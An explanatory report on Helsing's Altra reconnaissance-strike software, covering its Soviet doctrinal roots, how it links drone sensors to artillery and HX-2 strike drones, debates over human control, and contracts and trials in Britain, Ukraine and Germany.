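# Helsing's Altra software for reconnaissance and strike

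## What Altra is and where it came from

Altra is battlefield software from Helsing, a German defence company. It combines reports from drones and other sensors, helps an operator identify and locate targets, and coordinates the strike drones and artillery that attack them. The best-documented user is the British Army. Its Project ASGARD, a programme to find and strike targets faster and at longer range, includes Altra, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing involved in British Army’s ASGARD project to improve targeting*. Ukrainian soldiers fly the HX-2, a Helsing strike drone that works with Altra, and the German army will soon receive the drone too, as DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) reported in July. However, news about who flies the drone is often weak evidence about who runs the software, and vice versa.

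The title of Helsing's product page, *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, uses an army abbreviation for reconnaissance-strike. This means linking the sensors that find targets directly to the weapons that attack them, to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. The idea is Soviet and decades older than Helsing. Soldiers call anything that acts on a target, such as a drone, howitzer or mortar, an effector.

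### The reconnaissance-strike idea

From the late 1970s Soviet planners put more weight on fighting a European war with conventional weapons. To do that they had to find and destroy NATO's nuclear launchers before NATO could use them, but the delay between finding a target and striking it made this difficult. As Vego explained in *Recce-Strike Complexes in Soviet Theory and Practice* (1990), an army used to reconnoitre a target twice, once before planning the action and again just before the strike, and a tank unit could drive off in between.

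The Soviet answer was the "reconnaissance-strike complex", which joined sensors, a control centre and precise long-range weapons in one automated system, so that nobody needed the second look. Commanders would assemble a complex for a particular task from whatever they had, and the same sensor could belong to two complexes at once. Soviet writers used "strike" for complexes with aircraft and missiles, and called those with guns and rocket artillery "reconnaissance-fire complexes". The target was supposed to be destroyed within six to ten minutes of being identified, and in good conditions shells might land two minutes after recognition. These figures were design goals. Soviet writers discussed American systems at length but never wrote directly about their own, so Vego had to infer a good deal.

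Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, concluded that surveillance and long-range weapons had become good enough to make concentrations of ground troops obsolete, according to Small Wars Journal's *Drone Warfare in Ukraine* (2026).

For a long time, Russian artillery lacked a good way to spot targets, because European Russia is flat and observers had little high ground to look from. Drones solved that. By 2018, Russian units exercising in the southern Urals were reporting three to four minutes from detection to engagement, according to *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age* (Grau and Bartles, 2018). One Russian general put it at ten seconds. Drone operators still had to work out the coordinates and pass them to observers in an artillery reconnaissance vehicle, who passed them to the officers controlling the fire. Software such as Altra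 is supposed to speed up this relay.

Russia made the idea work on a small front in Ukraine but not on a large one. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found in *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* (2026) that during the fighting in the Donbas in 2014 and 2015, Russian units routinely attacked targets within minutes of detecting them, because they could fill a small area with sensors. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, the front was far too long for that. Some Ukrainian soldiers remembered a lag of close to three hours between detection and fire, although other attacks came quickly. Russia compensated with massed fire, and one journalist saw 480 rockets fall on a single position. This stopped working once Ukrainian units dispersed and the American HIMARS rocket launcher began destroying Russian ammunition stores.

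The Lancet was part of what came next. It is a loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that can wait over an area until an operator directs it at a target. A separate reconnaissance drone, typically the Z-16, found the target, kept it in view and relayed the Lancet's signal. The Z-16 could fly for four hours and the Lancet for only 40 minutes, so it made sense to use separate drones to find and strike targets. The Z-16's operator then watched the strike and ordered another if it missed. Across three sectors of the front, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans found less Russian shelling when Lancet use was higher. The correlation is weak, at about −0.3, and they acknowledge that Russia may have used Lancets to make up for a shortage of guns.

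The Russian and Ukrainian armies both came to rely on drones, often from the bottom up, because front-line units needed cheap reconnaissance and strike in very large numbers, as Meduza's *how drones change everything and nothing* (2025) recounts. With so many drones, somebody has to decide which drone's report goes to which gun. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* estimates that unmanned systems now carry out up to 80 percent of Russian fire missions, and argues that innovation has therefore moved to the software that manages drones and connects them to artillery. Ukraine had such software early. Helsing's *Lessons from Ukraine*, an essay looking back on twelve months of war, credits a Ukrainian system called GIS Arta with helping outnumbered gunners gain local superiority at a time and place of their choosing, in some cases against odds of 12 to 1.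 Helsing has an interest in crediting software because it sells software, but CSIS, which has no such product to sell, gives a similar account of the Russian side.

Jamming makes the problem harder. A drone ordinarily needs satellite navigation to determine its position, and a radio link to send back video and receive commands. Electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving radio links, satellite navigation and sensors, can disrupt any of these, and fast software on the ground is then of little help. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drones on the Front Line for Ukraine’s Counteroffensive* reports that a lecturer at Dronnitsa, a Russian drone conference, said friendly electronic warfare and air defence often caused more losses than Ukraine did. One remedy is on-board autonomy, in which a computer on the drone can navigate, or follow a target, when the data link fails.

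### Helsing and its products

Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded Helsing in Munich in 2021. Reil had started a games company, Scherf had worked in the German defence ministry and Köhler was a machine-learning engineer. At first the company made only software. Its World Economic Forum profile, *Helsing*, describes turning raw sensor data into an "information advantage for democratic governments". Helsing pledges to sell only to democracies, but that pledge does not settle what a customer's soldiers must check before they attack.

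Helsing's early business was putting AI into other firms' equipment. In September 2022 it agreed with the German arms manufacturer Rheinmetall to develop software-based systems together and retrofit existing platforms, according to Shephard Media's *Rheinmetall joins Helsing to accelerate AI for land systems*. The partnership fell through in 2024. Helsing began operating in Ukraine in November 2022, according to a company fact sheet (Helsing, 2025). In February 2024 Scherf signed a memorandum with the Ukrainian government that covered AI for drones made in Ukraine, according to *AI in Ukrainian-made drones* from Ukraine's Ministry of Strategic Industries.

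Helsing later began selling its own loitering munitions, the HF-1 and the HX-2, whose names are easy to confuse. The HF-1 is a fairly cheap strike drone with a plywood fuselage, built by Ukrainian manufacturers. The HX-2 is a later Helsing design, built at the company's own factory in southern Germany. Kyiv Independent's *German company to manufacture 6,000 AI-powered drones for Ukraine* distinguishes between orders for the two, which some reports do not. The German newspaper Bild called Helsing's drones "mini-Taurus", after the Taurus cruise missile, but Ukrinform's *Combat AI from Europe* rightly rejects the comparison.

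The HX-2 weighs 12 kg, is 1.12 m long and carries a 4.5 kg warhead, according to Shephard Media's *Details revealed on new UAS munition destined for Ukraine*. It has X-shaped wings and electric propellers, and navigates without satellites by comparing landmarks with a stored map. Helsing says its range is up to 100 km. Shephard Media gives its top speed as 250 km/h, but GlobalSpec's *U.K. defense company Helsing has developed a new, fully software-based type of strike drone* gives 136 mph, or about 220 km/h.

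In the Russian theory of recce-strike, as Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe it, artillery and loitering munitions cover the first 40 km behind the enemy's front line, and heavier rockets and aircraft cover the zone from there to 200 km. A 12 kg drone with a range of 100 km reaches well into the second zone, so the old distinction between "fire" and "strike" matters less than it did. But even at 250 km/h, a 100 km flight takes 24 minutes. A target vehicle may move in that time, so the drone may have to find it again, however quickly the software assigns a weapon.

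Altra is the software that connects these drones, and other equipment, to the people in charge. Helsing describes the HX-2 as "natively integrated" with Altra but also lists connections to artillery, mortars and other companies' drones, so an army could in principle use Altra without owning any Helsing drones. In its launch statement for the HX-2, Helsing (2024) wrote that several of the drones can form a swarm under one operator *when* they operate as part of Altra, which suggests that they can also fly without it. In the same statement, Helsing credits its experience in Ukraine for the drone's resistance to jamming but makes no such claim for Altra.

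Most of Helsing's other products are for uses outside land combat. Cirra is for electronic warfare, Centaur pilots combat aircraft, Lura is for underwater surveillance, the SG-1 is an underwater glider, and the CA-1 Europa is an unmanned combat aircraft still in development. In October 2026 Helsing added CONTRA, an air-defence system with two interceptor missiles, which hartpunkt's *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush* (2026) describes as autonomous.

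Clarity, which Helsing presented in Berlin on 11 November 2026, is closer to Altra. The German defence site hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026) calls it an agent-based AI platform for recognising and assigning targets, which sounds like what Altra does. The aviation site aero.de's *Helsing stellt Palantir-Alternative vor* (2026) emphasises threat analysis and defence planning. It says Clarity searches large amounts of data for forces, installations and positions, and prepares the results so that an army can attack each target with a suitable weapon. Altra works closer to the engagement itself, using live feeds from drones and spotters. The two overlap in matching targets with weapons.

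### When Altra became public

Altra was public under that name by 2 December 2024, when the HX-2 launch statement mentioned it as an existing product. Descriptions of it as new in 2025 are therefore wrong.

Altra was probably on show about ten weeks earlier. Shephard Media's *Helsing and General Dynamics detail AI for Bowman network* reports that Helsing's British arm and the vehicle maker General Dynamics connected Altra to Bowman, the British Army's radio network, aboard an Ajax armoured reconnaissance vehicle. They demonstrated the system at DVD 2024, a defence vehicle show at Millbrook in England, where the Ajax could automatically detect, track and geolocate armoured vehicles. The show ran on 18 and 19 September, according to a preview by General Dynamics (2024). The preview describes an Ajax that would automatically pass targets to another Ajax, but it doesn't mention Helsing or Altra.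 The Shephard Media article is undated, so although it is good evidence that the software was at the show, it is weaker evidence that anyone was publicly calling it Altra by then.

The trial had lasted nine months, so the work would have started around the beginning of 2024. It paired Altra with a crewed vehicle and an army radio months before Helsing first showed the HX-2 drone, so Altra was not introduced as an accessory to that drone.

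### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of the argument over software like this turns on two distinctions, which people often run together.

With a human in the loop, a system cannot attack until a person approves. For example, a drone circling above a truck cannot strike until the operator presses a button. With a human on the loop, the system can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. For example, a ship's gun fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can switch it off.

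The other distinction concerns what the machine does. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. For example, it might mark a tank on a map and suggest the nearest howitzer, and an officer then decides whether to give the order. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without a further human decision. One example is a munition that someone launches over an area and that then picks out a radar transmitter and dives into it.

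Helsing describes Altra's targeting functions as decision support, in which the software suggests which effector should take which target and the operator coordinates the attack. Scherf promised "full human control and oversight" in the HX-2's launch statement, and the Odessa Journal reports that the operator always makes the final decision to strike. But Altra also directs drones that have some autonomy of their own, and the amount can vary. Barone (2026) reports in *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* that the operator's interface on the HX-2 training simulator offers several modes, from highly assisted to more manual. GlobalSpec writes that the drone can search for a target, re-identify it and strike it without a continuous data connection. The operator can still have the final decision if they approve the target before the link drops, but on a long flight the drone could hit it twenty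 minutes after that approval.

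## How Altra links sensors to weapons

Helsing divides Altra into four components: Ground Station, ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), Strike and Indirect Fires. Indirect fire is artillery or mortar fire at a target that the gun crew can't see. Helsing's product page lists the components with little explanation. Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture capital firm, matches Altra ISR to reconnaissance drones, Altra Strike to the HX-2 and other strike drones, and Altra Indirect Fires to artillery. Operators use the Ground Station to see the targets and coordinate the attacks.

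### From a sighting to a strike

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a tank at the edge of a wood. The steps in this example follow Helsing's public descriptions of Altra and the HX-2.

Software searches the drone's video for anything that might be a military vehicle and marks that part of the image. It runs on the drone in real time, as Rozouvan reported in *DSEI 2025* (2025). The software may miss a tank under a camouflage net, or it may mark a tractor. Making it more sensitive means it misses fewer tanks but marks more tractors, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

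The software then classifies the object with a label such as "main battle tank". The label can be wrong, and even a correct one doesn't show whose tank it is or whether it is a wreck. On the HX-2, this automatic target recognition considers an object's context as well as its appearance, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*. In July 2025 Helsing's vice-president of sales, Simon Brünjes, said that Ukraine would not use this function on the HX-2, to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens, according to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*. The HX-2 was still awaiting qualification in Ukraine at the time, so this may have changed. But Ukraine had already used several hundred HF-1 drones, which run the same software, so it had some experience with it.

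To attack the tank, an army needs its coordinates. Helsing says Altra can locate targets without satellite navigation but does not describe the method. The usual approach is to calculate the target's position from the drone's position and height and the direction of its camera. An error in the camera direction shifts the result more as distance increases. If the direction is off by one degree, a tank two kilometres away will appear about 35 metres from its true position. This matters more for an ordinary artillery shell than for a strike drone, which can look for the tank again when it arrives.

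Altra then adds the tank to the common operational picture, a shared, continuously updated map of friendly and enemy forces that appears on ground stations and handheld devices. The software builds this map from live reconnaissance drone feeds, spotters' reports and other sources through sensor fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where. If two drones locate the same tank and each is typically off by 20 metres, averaging their estimates cuts the typical error to about 14 metres if the errors are independent. If both drones rely on the same faulty map, they will be wrong in the same direction and averaging won't help. The software must also determine whether two reports concern one tank or two. A mistake puts a nonexistent tank on the map or hides a real one, and even a correct entry goes out of date when the tank moves.

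Once the tank is on the map, Altra suggests a weapon to use against it. Helsing says these AI-aided assignments reduce the load on the operator, but it doesn't say which factors the software uses. A sensible suggestion would depend at least on range, ammunition, time to reach the target and what else is nearby. If this information is outdated or incomplete, the software may suggest a howitzer that has run out of shells or, much worse, a strike that endangers a nearby school.

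The operator can accept the suggestion or choose differently. If the weapon is an HX-2, the operator decides twice, according to UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status*, which reprints a hartpunkt article on a briefing by Niklas Köhler. The drone receives a target report with coordinates and a description, and the operator orders the launch. The drone flies to the area and finds the reported target, such as a tank, by itself. It attacks after the operator confirms that it has found the right target. The article describes the operator as "on the loop", but if the drone has to wait for confirmation, the operator is *in* the loop. An operator who sees a label with a poor image may approve a mistake that the software made several steps earlier.

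Köhler says the last three seconds of the attack decide whether the drone hits. The drone has to correct for the wind, the target's movement and its own speed, with no time to recover from an error. If the tank's crew fires smoke grenades, the drone can't see the tank move and will probably miss. Helsing hopes to train it to wait for the smoke to clear or to approach from another angle. The HX-2 passed the German military's tests of its final approach and warhead in November 2026, but the procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the success rate, according to Höller (2026), in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*. The crews in those trials attacked designated targets, so the results don't show how well Altra finds targets or assigns weapons.

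A howitzer's first shell often misses, so an observer watches where it lands and sends a correction. If it falls 100 metres short, the crew aims 100 metres further. Altra automates this correction, and Helsing says this speeds up the decision chain. However, smoke can hide the impact, and when several guns fire at once, the software could attribute a shell to the wrong gun.

Finally, another drone or a spotter has to check whether the tank still works, because an HX-2 destroys itself in the attack and its video ends on impact. Mistaking a burning decoy for the tank leaves a working tank on the battlefield, and attacking a tank that looks intact but is already out of action wastes a second drone.

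### Why jamming pushes computation onto the drone

Helsing says that Altra combines computing on the drone with a network that keeps working when connections degrade. A drone that analyses its own images only has to send a short message with the type of target, the place and the time, which is more likely than video to get through a poor connection. Sending all the video to the ground would let a bigger computer run bigger models, but video needs a lot of radio capacity, and jamming can cut it off.

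On-board autonomy lets the HX-2 drone navigate without satellites. Its downward-facing camera continuously matches hundreds of terrain features to a stored map, in daylight and in limited visibility, Calibre Defence reports. This is presumably harder over snow or open water, where there is little to match, or where shelling has changed the ground since the map was made. The drone can also keep tracking its target if the remote-steering link fails during the final approach.

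Helsing went further in December 2024, telling Janes that on-board AI makes the HX-2 "immune to electronic warfare". If that means the drone can find and attack a target without a link, it is hard to reconcile with the confirmation step. If the link fails after launch but before the operator confirms the target, the drone must either give up or attack without confirmation, and Helsing's public descriptions don't make clear which. The drone also can't receive new information once the link fails, such as a report that friendly soldiers have reached the wood.

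The best public figures on jamming come from the US Army, which flew the HX-2 drone in an exercise in Lithuania. Großwald's *US Army Evaluates Helsing’s HX-2 Loitering Munition at Project Flytrap in Lithuania* reports 15 hits and two near misses in 17 sorties. This is a good result, but with so few flights the true hit rate could plausibly be from about two-thirds to nearly 100 percent. Großwald doesn't report how strong the jamming was. The figures also cover only the drone's performance and don't measure Altra's sensor fusion or choice of weapons.

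### One operator, several drones

According to Rozouvan, Altra generates a plan for the whole swarm so that one person can control several HX-2s, while teams of soldiers prepare and launch the drones. An operator can use the ground station to upload a mission, take control of a drone or designate a target. Contrary Research adds that operators can redirect drones mid-mission when new information arrives, although this requires a working link.

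Altra can also coordinate strike drones and artillery so that they hit at the same time. One purpose is a saturation attack, which sends more weapons at once than the defenders can stop.

Helsing's *Europe’s tech leaders join forces for sovereign control of drone swarms* (2025) uses "swarming" for drones that coordinate among themselves rather than follow a shared plan from the ground, and presents it as the next step in battlefield autonomy. If the defenders shoot down one drone, the others can take over its target only if they can communicate with each other or with the ground, so the difference matters when the link to the ground fails.

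Saturation also makes confirmation harder. If eight HX-2s reach eight tanks at the same moment, the operator has seconds to confirm eight targets. The operator could stagger the arrivals, but then the defenders could deal with the drones one at a time. Approving the whole group would be faster, but nobody would have checked each target. Helsing has not published how many drones one operator can handle or how Altra resolves this.

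### Systematic and other companies' equipment

Altra exchanges data with other companies' artillery, mortars and drones through open interfaces. Helsing also lists remote-controlled weapon stations, but it doesn't name the models Altra already works with.

The Ajax trial with General Dynamics is the clearest public example. Calibre Defence's *HX-2* reports that the engineers added Altra without changing the vehicle's sight, and that the crew could then pass Altra's detections to a command vehicle called Athena. From there the data entered the British Army's battle management system. In principle, any suitable weapon on that network could attack a target the Ajax had found.

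For the wider network, Helsing partnered with Systematic, a Danish company that makes SitaWare, command-and-control software that more than 50 nations use to direct their forces. The two companies announced the partnership at a London arms fair on 10 September 2025. Lunden (2025) reports in *Helsing integrates with Systematic to power drone swarms and more* that neither company invested in the other and that they declined to disclose the financial terms. They had already worked together on Project ASGARD and in "a couple" of other countries, Scherf said in Breaking Defense's *Helsing, Systematic partner on AI enabled swarm capabilities for European recon strikes* (2025).

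Under the partnership, Altra plans and runs the drones' missions, while SitaWare provides the wider picture of friendly and enemy forces. Commanders use SitaWare to draw up target lists, write orders, assign weapons and coordinate the airspace so that a shell doesn't hit a friendly drone. A Systematic spokesperson said Helsing's software essentially controls the drones' flight (Howe, 2025, *DSEI UK 2025*). In the tank example, the reconnaissance drone's report would go into SitaWare, where headquarters staff could put the tank on a target list, clear the airspace and order a strike. Altra would manage the HX-2's mission, and the staff would then use SitaWare to assess the damage.

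Altra and Systematic's SitaWare both maintain a common operational picture and handle artillery. Systematic's *SitaWare Fire Support* describes a module that sends fire missions from observers to gun crews, shows whether each mission has clearance to fire, and keeps a log. According to Østergaard in *Systematic and Helsing to make drones an integral part of future military*, an operator can also activate a drone swarm from a SitaWare screen. An army that uses both products therefore has to decide which one holds the authoritative record. Otherwise, if SitaWare lists a tank as destroyed and Altra still shows it as a target, somebody may send another drone.

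### The "10x force multiplier" claim

Helsing's product page calls Altra "A 10x Force Multiplier" in a heading, with no measurement to support it. Taken literally, this means that a unit with Altra is as effective as ten units without it. Rozouvan reported a narrower claim by Maxwell Adams, a product director at Helsing, about Altra combined with SitaWare. Adams said missions could be "10 times faster" than when a single operator flies a single drone and reviews the imagery after the mission.

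Waiting for a drone to return with its footage is an easy baseline to beat, because an army watching live video avoids that delay even without Altra. Russian artillery was already reporting delays of only a few minutes in 2018.

Altra also speeds up the whole attack by a smaller factor than it speeds up the steps before launch, because the weapon still has to fly to the target. If Altra cut the time people need to pass on a sighting and choose a weapon from 20 minutes to two, an attack with a shell that flies for one minute would take three minutes instead of 21, which is seven times faster. An attack with an HX-2 that flies for 24 minutes to a target 100 km away would take 26 minutes instead of 44, which is only 1.7 times faster. Systematic's claim that its software can deliver a decision within three to six seconds likewise covers only one part of the process.

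To test the claim, an army would have to compare similar units with and without Altra, using the same drones and guns against the same targets and jamming. It would need to record the time from first detection to strike, how many real targets each unit destroyed, how many wrong ones it attacked, and how many operators and munitions it used. If the army measured only time, a unit that attacked the wrong targets faster would appear to perform better. Helsing has published no such comparison, and Barone concluded in March 2026 that such gains are difficult to verify from open sources.

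Helsing has not published the design of Altra's models, the data it trained them on, or their error rates. Köhler has given a few details about the HX-2's flight software. UAS Vision reports that Helsing destroyed an average of 30 drones a week for about two years, or roughly 3,000 in total, and used the data to build a simulator. Köhler estimates that a system needs 3,000 to 4,000 test flights before it can hit targets accurately in a wide range of conditions. This testing was mostly about flying to a target and hitting it, and it does not show how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank.

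## Contracts, trials and front-line use

The table lists which Helsing product each army bought or tested, according to public reports, because an army that ordered HX-2 drones may not also have Altra.

| Contract or trial | Date | Helsing product bought or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ajax vehicle trial, Britain | 2024 | Altra |
| Project ASGARD, Britain | from January 2025 | Altra |
| 4,000 strike drones for Ukraine | 2024 | HF-1 |
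| 6,000 strike drones for Ukraine | announced February 2025 | HX-2 |
| Front-line trials, Ukraine | reported January 2026 | HX-2 |
| Test contract and larger purchase, Germany | April 2025 and February 2026 | HX-2 |
| Uranos KI, Germany | approved December 2025 | not named |
| EU trial in Portugal | September and October 2026 | HX-2 |
| Live-warhead trials, Germany | November 2026 | HX-2 |
| German exercise in Lithuania | November 2026 | a strike drone, and Clarity |

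### Britain's Project ASGARD

The British Army signed the first contracts for Project ASGARD in January 2025 and took the system to an exercise in Estonia that May, which is very quick for a defence project. It presumably helped that Altra already existed and that Helsing and General Dynamics had connected it to the army's Bowman radios the year before.

Officials have claimed that such technology will make the army much more lethal. General Sir Roly Walker, the army's professional head, promised in July 2024 to double its lethality by 2027 and triple it by 2030. The government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised an army ten times more lethal. These are targets for the whole army, not results from Estonia, and Walker set his six months before the first ASGARD contracts.

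"Lethality" also has no fixed unit. Suppose a brigade has 100 strike drones, and better software lets it use them all in one day instead of five. It would destroy targets five times as fast that day, then have no drones left. Over the week it might destroy no more than before, unless the software also chose better targets.

An exercise can measure how long soldiers take to order a strike after detecting a target, but it is much worse at showing how many strikes would hit in combat, because nobody is shooting back and the jamming is usually milder than at the front. ASGARD also combines several companies' products, including Systematic's SitaWare, so even a good result would be hard to credit to Altra alone.

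### Ukraine's orders

In 2024 Helsing agreed to supply Ukraine with 4,000 HF-1 drones, which it produced with a Ukrainian company, Kyiv Post reports. It had delivered 1,950 of them by July 2025, and a German aid package in January 2026 included 600 more, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). In February 2025 Helsing announced that it would make 6,000 HX-2 drones for Ukraine. The 4,000 and 6,000 totals may include some of the same drones, because Helsing and its customers were converting the HF-1 contract to HX-2s.

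The German armed forces pay for these drones, so deliveries are weak evidence that Ukrainian units want them. A unit that gets a free drone may use it or leave it in storage.

### The Bloomberg report

On 19 January 2026 Bloomberg reported that Ukraine had paused further orders from Helsing after problems in front-line tests. Its reporters had spoken to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones performed. They had also seen a presentation dated 20 November 2025, compiled by a unit under General Gunter Schneider, head of the armed forces department at the German Defence Ministry.

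According to the presentation, about 40% of the HF-1s delivered were still in Ukraine's inventory, or roughly 800 drones if deliveries had stayed near 1,950. Ukrainian critics considered the HF-1 too expensive and ineffective. When Ukraine's 14th Regiment tested the HX-2 at the front, only 25% of the drones launched. Neither Kyiv Post nor European Pravda gives the number of attempts, and two launches out of eight would be much weaker evidence than 20 out of 80.

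The drones also lacked AI components. Helsing was supposed to supply midcourse guidance, which navigates on the way to the target; visual target acquisition, which finds the target in the camera image; and terminal guidance, which steers the final approach. Kyiv Post writes that both the HF-1 and the HX-2 lacked the components for all three. European Pravda writes only that some components were missing from the HX-2.

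Three of Bloomberg's sources said that jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their operators. This is consistent with the drones lacking AI functions, which they need to finish an attack without that link. If the HF-1 lacked these functions too, Ukraine's use of that drone was also a poor test of Helsing's AI.

Germany did not plan another order until Ukraine expressed interest. So the "pause" was partly a matter of who would ask first.

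### Helsing's reply

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected several of Bloomberg's conclusions, including the high rate of failed launches. It also said the contract had provided from the start for a switch from the HF-1 to the HX-2, so the conversion was not a sign of failure. In The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, a spokesperson called Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified".

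The German ministry's response supports part of that. A spokeswoman said the ministry's management had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation. But she did not say its figures were wrong, and a working-level document can be accurate without senior approval. Ukraine declined to comment on classified information.

As evidence of demand, Helsing said that more than six Ukrainian units had made concrete requests for the HX-2 and that the unit behind the recent tests wanted over 1,000 more, Chomsky reported in *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*. The company also said that Ukraine had approved the drone for front-line use and listed it in the army's central ordering system, and that Helsing was delivering several hundred a month. The Defense Post instead described the 1,000 as orders the army had already placed. A unit's request is different from a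 funded order, especially when another country pays, so units may have been asking for the drone while the two governments held back.

Helsing also pointed to hit rates close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. This doesn't answer the complaint about launches. If only 25 of 100 drones take off and all 25 hit, the hit rate per flight is 100% even though 75 drones failed to launch. Helsing's comment that the hit rate of its "first flights" in Ukraine was encouraging has the same limitation.

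Page wrote in *Germany awards Stark and Helsing contracts to deliver next-generation strike drones* (2026) that the HX-2 reportedly hit its target in five of 14 deployments in Ukraine. DroneXL, a trade blog, mentions a Ukrainian briefing that attributed a 36% hit rate to Russian electronic warfare. This is probably the same result, since five out of 14 is 36%. Helsing denies the result. Even if the count is right, with only 14 deployments the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 61%.

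### What has happened since

Ukraine stuck with the HX-2. In July 2026, 24 Канал's *Секретний завод у Німеччині випускає ударні дрони зі штучним інтелектом для України*, citing the New York Times, reported that Helsing was mass-producing the drone for Ukraine and that Ukrainian soldiers were using it at the front.

By October, a defence industry source described growing demand and thousands of Ukrainian missions since October 2025, according to *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns* (Rozouvan, 2026). The source said some units praised the drone for reaching targets near the city of Donetsk, where Russian jamming of the Starlink satellite network kept other drones away. The source called these soldiers "our end-users", so the source probably has a stake in the drone's success. It would be hard to fly thousands of missions with a drone that usually fails to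 launch, unless Helsing had fixed the problem by then. But the source gave no hit rate.

Helsing did give a strike rate for a trial in Portugal, which the European Defence Agency organised with the Portuguese armed forces from 21 September to 14 October 2026. The company told Rozouvan that the HX-2 achieved a "100% strike rate" over three weeks, including against moving targets, while jamming blocked satellite navigation all the way to the target. This bears on the Ukrainian complaints because it suggests that the drone's own navigation now works. However, Helsing's description doesn't mention jamming of the radio link, which is what Bloomberg's sources complained about.

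None of these accounts of the HX-2 in Ukraine shows that its crews use Altra. Helsing's software might be choosing their targets, or they might be typing in coordinates from a Ukrainian system.

### Germany's loitering munitions

Germany was late to buy loitering munitions and started with a batch for testing. On 17 April 2025 the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, announced two contracts for "a large number" of these drones. Combat troops would try them, work them into their tactics and report back before the leadership decided whether to buy more. Helsing's Simon Brünjes confirmed in July that one of the contracts was for the HX-2, according to Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*.

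Brünjes also estimated that Germany would need 120,000 HX-2s in a war, enough to fire 2,000 a day for the 60 days it would take to increase production, and 200,000 to allow for attacks on the depots. As a sales executive, he had reason to aim high, but the estimate shows that Helsing thinks of the drone as ammunition that an army uses up in bulk. Helsing's first factory could make 450 a month at the time, and the company planned to reach 2,500 a month with a second.

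All 17 HX-2 flights in the German trials of October 2025 succeeded, according to DroneXL, compared with five hits in 14 attempts reported from Ukraine. If the drone had the same chance of success in both places, luck would produce a gap that large only about once in 10,000 times. More likely explanations are Russian jamming and differences in the drone's configuration, the crews' training, and what each side counted as a success.

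The other contract went to Stark, a Berlin company whose Virtus drone is larger and takes off vertically. The Virtus missed on all four attempts in British and German trials that October. Stark called the misses a normal part of development. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, said he was satisfied with the drones' performance.

### The budget vote of February 2026

Helsing and Stark Defence got contracts of almost the same size despite their different results. On 25 February 2026 the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved about €268 million for each. The money was for 4,300 of Helsing's HX-2s and 2,200 of Stark's Virtus drones, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement*.

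Dividing each contract's value by the number of drones gives about €62,000 per HX-2 and €122,000 per Virtus. The real price per drone may be lower, because the contracts could also cover equipment and training, and an "innovation clause" requires the companies to keep supplying upgraded versions. The drones must also come with some way to control them. If the HX-2 contract includes Altra at all, it could be as part of a ground station, but the reports on the vote mention only the drone.

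The contracts came with options for much larger purchases. Page reports that, according to documents obtained by the Financial Times, the ceiling was €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. The committee cut both ceilings to €1 billion, about a third less for Helsing and two-thirds less for Stark, because it did not want to commit billions over many years without parliamentary control. Großwald writes that the ministry must return to parliament for each further batch, but DroneXL writes that the ministry needs new approval only to exceed the combined €2 billion.

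The Bundestag also required the drones to pass qualification, the full set of tests before a weapon enters service, before the army may buy them in series. The vote therefore did not immediately put 4,300 drones on order. As of November 2026, firm orders covered only the munitions for the qualification tests, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

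Germany would use up 4,300 drones in about two days at Brünjes's rate of 2,000 a day, but they would be enough for the army to learn how to use them. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, the head of the army, plans six drone units. The first, with 60 to 150 soldiers, should be ready by 2027, and the other five by 2029.

### The trials of November 2026

An important part of qualification is the "hot strike", in which the drone flies into a hard target with a live warhead. According to hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026), the Virtus passed in late August and the HX-2 passed at the Meppen test centre in mid-November 2026, but Höller dates both trials to the week of 9 November. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) also reports that both passed, and shows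 a Virtus flying low towards a Leopard 1, an old German tank.

Because the procurement office published no hit rates, outsiders cannot tell whether the HX-2 did better than the Virtus, or how much the Virtus had improved since its four misses. The German army can still learn from the trials whether its own version of the drone can reach a tank and set off its warhead as intended, which was unclear from the Ukrainian reports. The Bundeswehr has modified both drones, so the results may not apply to the ones in Ukraine.

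The procurement office planned the first deliveries and the start of training for the end of 2026. The army intends to equip its armoured brigade in Lithuania, Panzerbrigade 45, from 2027. The brigade will have about 5,000 soldiers when it is complete at the end of that year, and 1,800 are already there.

On 22 November, Freuding watched Helsing and Stark drones with inert warheads dive into main battle tanks at the Rudninkai training ground, near the Belarusian border. According to The Straits Times' *German army starts testing kamikaze drones and AI targeting tool in Lithuania* (2026), this was the army's first tactical test of the weapons, meaning that soldiers used them in an exercise rather than on a test range.

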